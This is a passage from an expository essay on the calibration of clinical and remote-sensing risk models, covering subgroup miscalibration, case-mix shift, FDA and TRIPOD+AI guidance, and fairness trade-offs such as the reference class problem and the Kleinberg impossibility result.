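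Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much a patient's risk estimate depends on which model produces it. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, then applied all of them to the same 100 patients. The models differed in statistical method, in how doctors had defined and recorded the measurements, in the hospital that supplied the data and in the random sample of 10,000 training cases. For the average patient, the middle 95% of the risk estimates spanned 39 percentage points. At a 10% threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of the models fell on the opposite side of the threshold from the majority, where the maximum possible is 50%.

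More training data did not reduce the disagreement much, since it was 12% with samples of 400. When only the random sample varied, the disagreement fell from 6% to 1% as the samples grew. Performance over all 100 patients stayed about the same. Some of the disagreement arises because models trained on patients from Rome or Malmö were used on patients from Leuven, and the training data were synthetic copies of real records. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that a benefit to the whole population is enough to justify using a model, but that its estimate should inform a doctor's decision rather than dictate it.

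The same problem arises across regions in maps made from satellite images. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026) notes that governments base forest carbon claims on such maps and aid agencies use them to assess damage. Suppose a map gives every pixel in two equally large regions a 30% probability of being cropland, but cropland actually covers 20% of the first region and 40% of the second. The map gives the correct total area of cropland, but overestimates it by half in the first region and underestimates it by a quarter in the second.

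A ministry in either region needs an error estimate for its own territory, based on a *probability sample*, in which every location has a known chance of selection. The sample must include enough locations in that territory to make the estimate reliable. The cropland layer of WorldCereal, a global crop map, is checked against a probability sample, whereas a canopy height map that Sialelli and colleagues use for comparison is evaluated on its own test set. Such a test can underestimate the error if the test areas overlap with the training areas, which can happen when researchers split the data along the overlapping tiles of the satellite archive.

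### When the mix of cases changes

Global calibration holds only for a particular mix of cases. The model that states 70% for every answer is calibrated when anatomy and dosage questions are equally common. If dosage questions make up a share $w$, its accuracy is

$$0.9\,(1-w) + 0.5\,w = 0.9 - 0.4\,w.$$

A model that states 70% confidence on every question, but is right on 90% of anatomy questions and 50% of dose questions, has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 when the two subjects are equally common. If dose questions rise to 80% of the total, the model is right 58% of the time and its ECE rises to 0.12, even though the model is the same. A model that states 90% for anatomy and 50% for doses stays calibrated whatever the mix, as long as its accuracy within each subject stays the same.

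A change in the mix of patients can also change the right decision. If the higher-risk group in the treatment example grows to 80% of patients, the average risk is 10.4%. Treating everyone then leads to a smaller loss than treating nobody (89.6 versus 93.6 units per 100 people), but the model still predicts 8%. Recalibrating on the new patients would raise the prediction to 10.4%, which would be right only until the mix changed again.

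*Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a loss of calibration. The researchers trained a model on NHANES, a US health survey that includes physical examinations, and tested it on BRFSS, a US telephone survey. Among the tenth of people with the highest predicted risks, all above 50%, only 40% to 45% had diabetes. Using the model to choose whom to screen had a positive net benefit at risk thresholds from 10% to about 18% and a negative one above that. Hoessly's condition then implies that fewer than 20% of the people selected at a 20% threshold had diabetes, so the model must also have overestimated many risks outside the top tenth. The two surveys differ in how they collect data as well as in whom they reach, so a different mix of people may explain only part of the failure.

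Treatment can make a good model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model correctly states that a group has a 12% risk without treatment. Doctors treat everyone in the group, and treatment halves the risk, so only 6% have the event. Recalibrating the model to 6% would put the group below the 10% treatment threshold, so doctors would stop treating it and the risk would return to 12%. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) therefore compares stated risks with the outcomes patients would have had without treatment. Nobody observes these outcomes for treated patients, so the comparison depends on assumptions about who gets treated.

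### Guidelines, regulators and audits

Reporting guidelines cover subgroups but do not set a standard for calibration within them. TRIPOD+AI is a 2024 guideline for studies of clinical prediction models. Item 23a of the *TRIPOD+AI Checklist* calls for performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups", and item 25 covers fairness in the interpretation of the results. Authors decide which subgroups are key, and a study that reports poor calibration in one of them can still comply. According to the University of Oxford, bias and fairness are among the main concerns of PROBAST+AI, a companion tool for judging the quality of such studies.

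In August 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published final guidance on plans for changing AI-enabled medical devices after approval. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that a manufacturer lists the changes in advance, and any change outside the plan needs a new submission. The changes can include improving performance for a defined subpopulation, and the manufacturer should specify whether each change is global or local. A manufacturer could presumably use such a plan to recalibrate a model for one patient group, but the guidance does not require this.

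The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which is nonbinding, gives advice on performance validation and includes an example of a model card, a short public description of a model. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, says the FDA increasingly expects developers to validate performance across representative populations. Testing on a representative population is a weaker requirement than calibration in each group, because errors in different groups can still cancel out.

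Documented cases in which subgroup calibration changed a clinical decision are harder to find. Recent studies mostly report calibration failures, as the Alzheimer's audit did for prediction intervals, or propose ways to look for them. In public synthetic patient data, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* found that a model had no detectable overall error but underestimated the risk of illness for a third of patient-years and overestimated it elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and even within it the error differed between racial groups, so checking only by region or only by race would have missed part of the problem.

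*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, includes the ECE within groups defined by race, sex, age and type of insurance. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) searches for miscalibration in skin cancer models across combinations of such groups, without fixing the list of combinations in advance. Both could inform a decision about whether to use a model, but proposing a test does not show that hospitals act on its results.

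### Objections to local checks

Local checks can lead to worse decisions when groups are small. Suppose a clinic uses 100 patients to estimate the risk for the second group in the treatment example. The true risk is 12%, but there is a more than 20% chance that nine or fewer of the patients will have the disease. The clinic would then conclude that the risk is below 10% and wrongly leave the group untreated. A shortage of data is a reason to use larger groups or to combine local and pooled estimates, but it is not evidence that the pooled estimate is right for the group.

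The choice of groups is also disputed. Barreñada and colleagues point out that every patient belongs to countless groups, a difficulty philosophers call the *reference class problem*. A 75-year-old non-smoker might belong to an age group with a risk of 12% and to a group of non-smokers with a risk of 7%. Both figures can be correct, but they lead to opposite decisions at a 10% threshold. The smaller group of 75-year-old non-smokers is more informative but has less data. Höltgen and Williamson argue that there is no single correct way to group cases. They add that groups based on a network's internal features may be hard to justify in questions of fairness, because their ethical meaning is unclear.

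The use of race is especially contested. *RISED* cites a 2020 review of at least thirteen widely used clinical algorithms that adjusted their results for race, and says these adjustments harmed patients. But evaluators can check calibration by race even if race is not an input to the model. Correcting an error found this way is harder. If race or a related variable is the only information that separates two groups, the model cannot assign them different risks without it.

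A model can also pass a local check when its predictions are wrong. Suppose two groups have a true risk of 12%, but doctors diagnose only half the cases in one of them. A model that predicts 6% for that group will look calibrated against the medical records. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, warn that nobody can detect such errors from the recorded data without knowing how the bias arose. They also show that if a person's inclusion in the data depends on both the outcome and group membership, calibration within the recorded groups may not hold in the population.

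Pfohl and colleagues also object to comparing groups by measures such as accuracy or the share of cases detected, because even the best possible model usually differs on these measures between groups with different risks. Calibration is an exception, since a model that outputs the true risk given all its inputs, including group membership, is calibrated in every group. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if base rates differ between two groups, a calibrated but imperfect model cannot have both the same average score for the sick in each group and the same average score for the healthy in each group.

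The treatment example shows how calibrated risks can lead to unequal treatment. A locally calibrated model assigns the first group a 4% risk and the second 12%, so the doctor treats everyone in the second group and nobody in the first. With no other information about the patients, the lowest-loss way to give sick people in both groups an equal chance of treatment is to treat nobody, which raises the average loss from 62 to 72 units per 100 people. Calibration does not determine whether equal access is worth that increase. Pfohl and colleagues hold that fairness depends on how a policy affects people's outcomes, not on the model alone.
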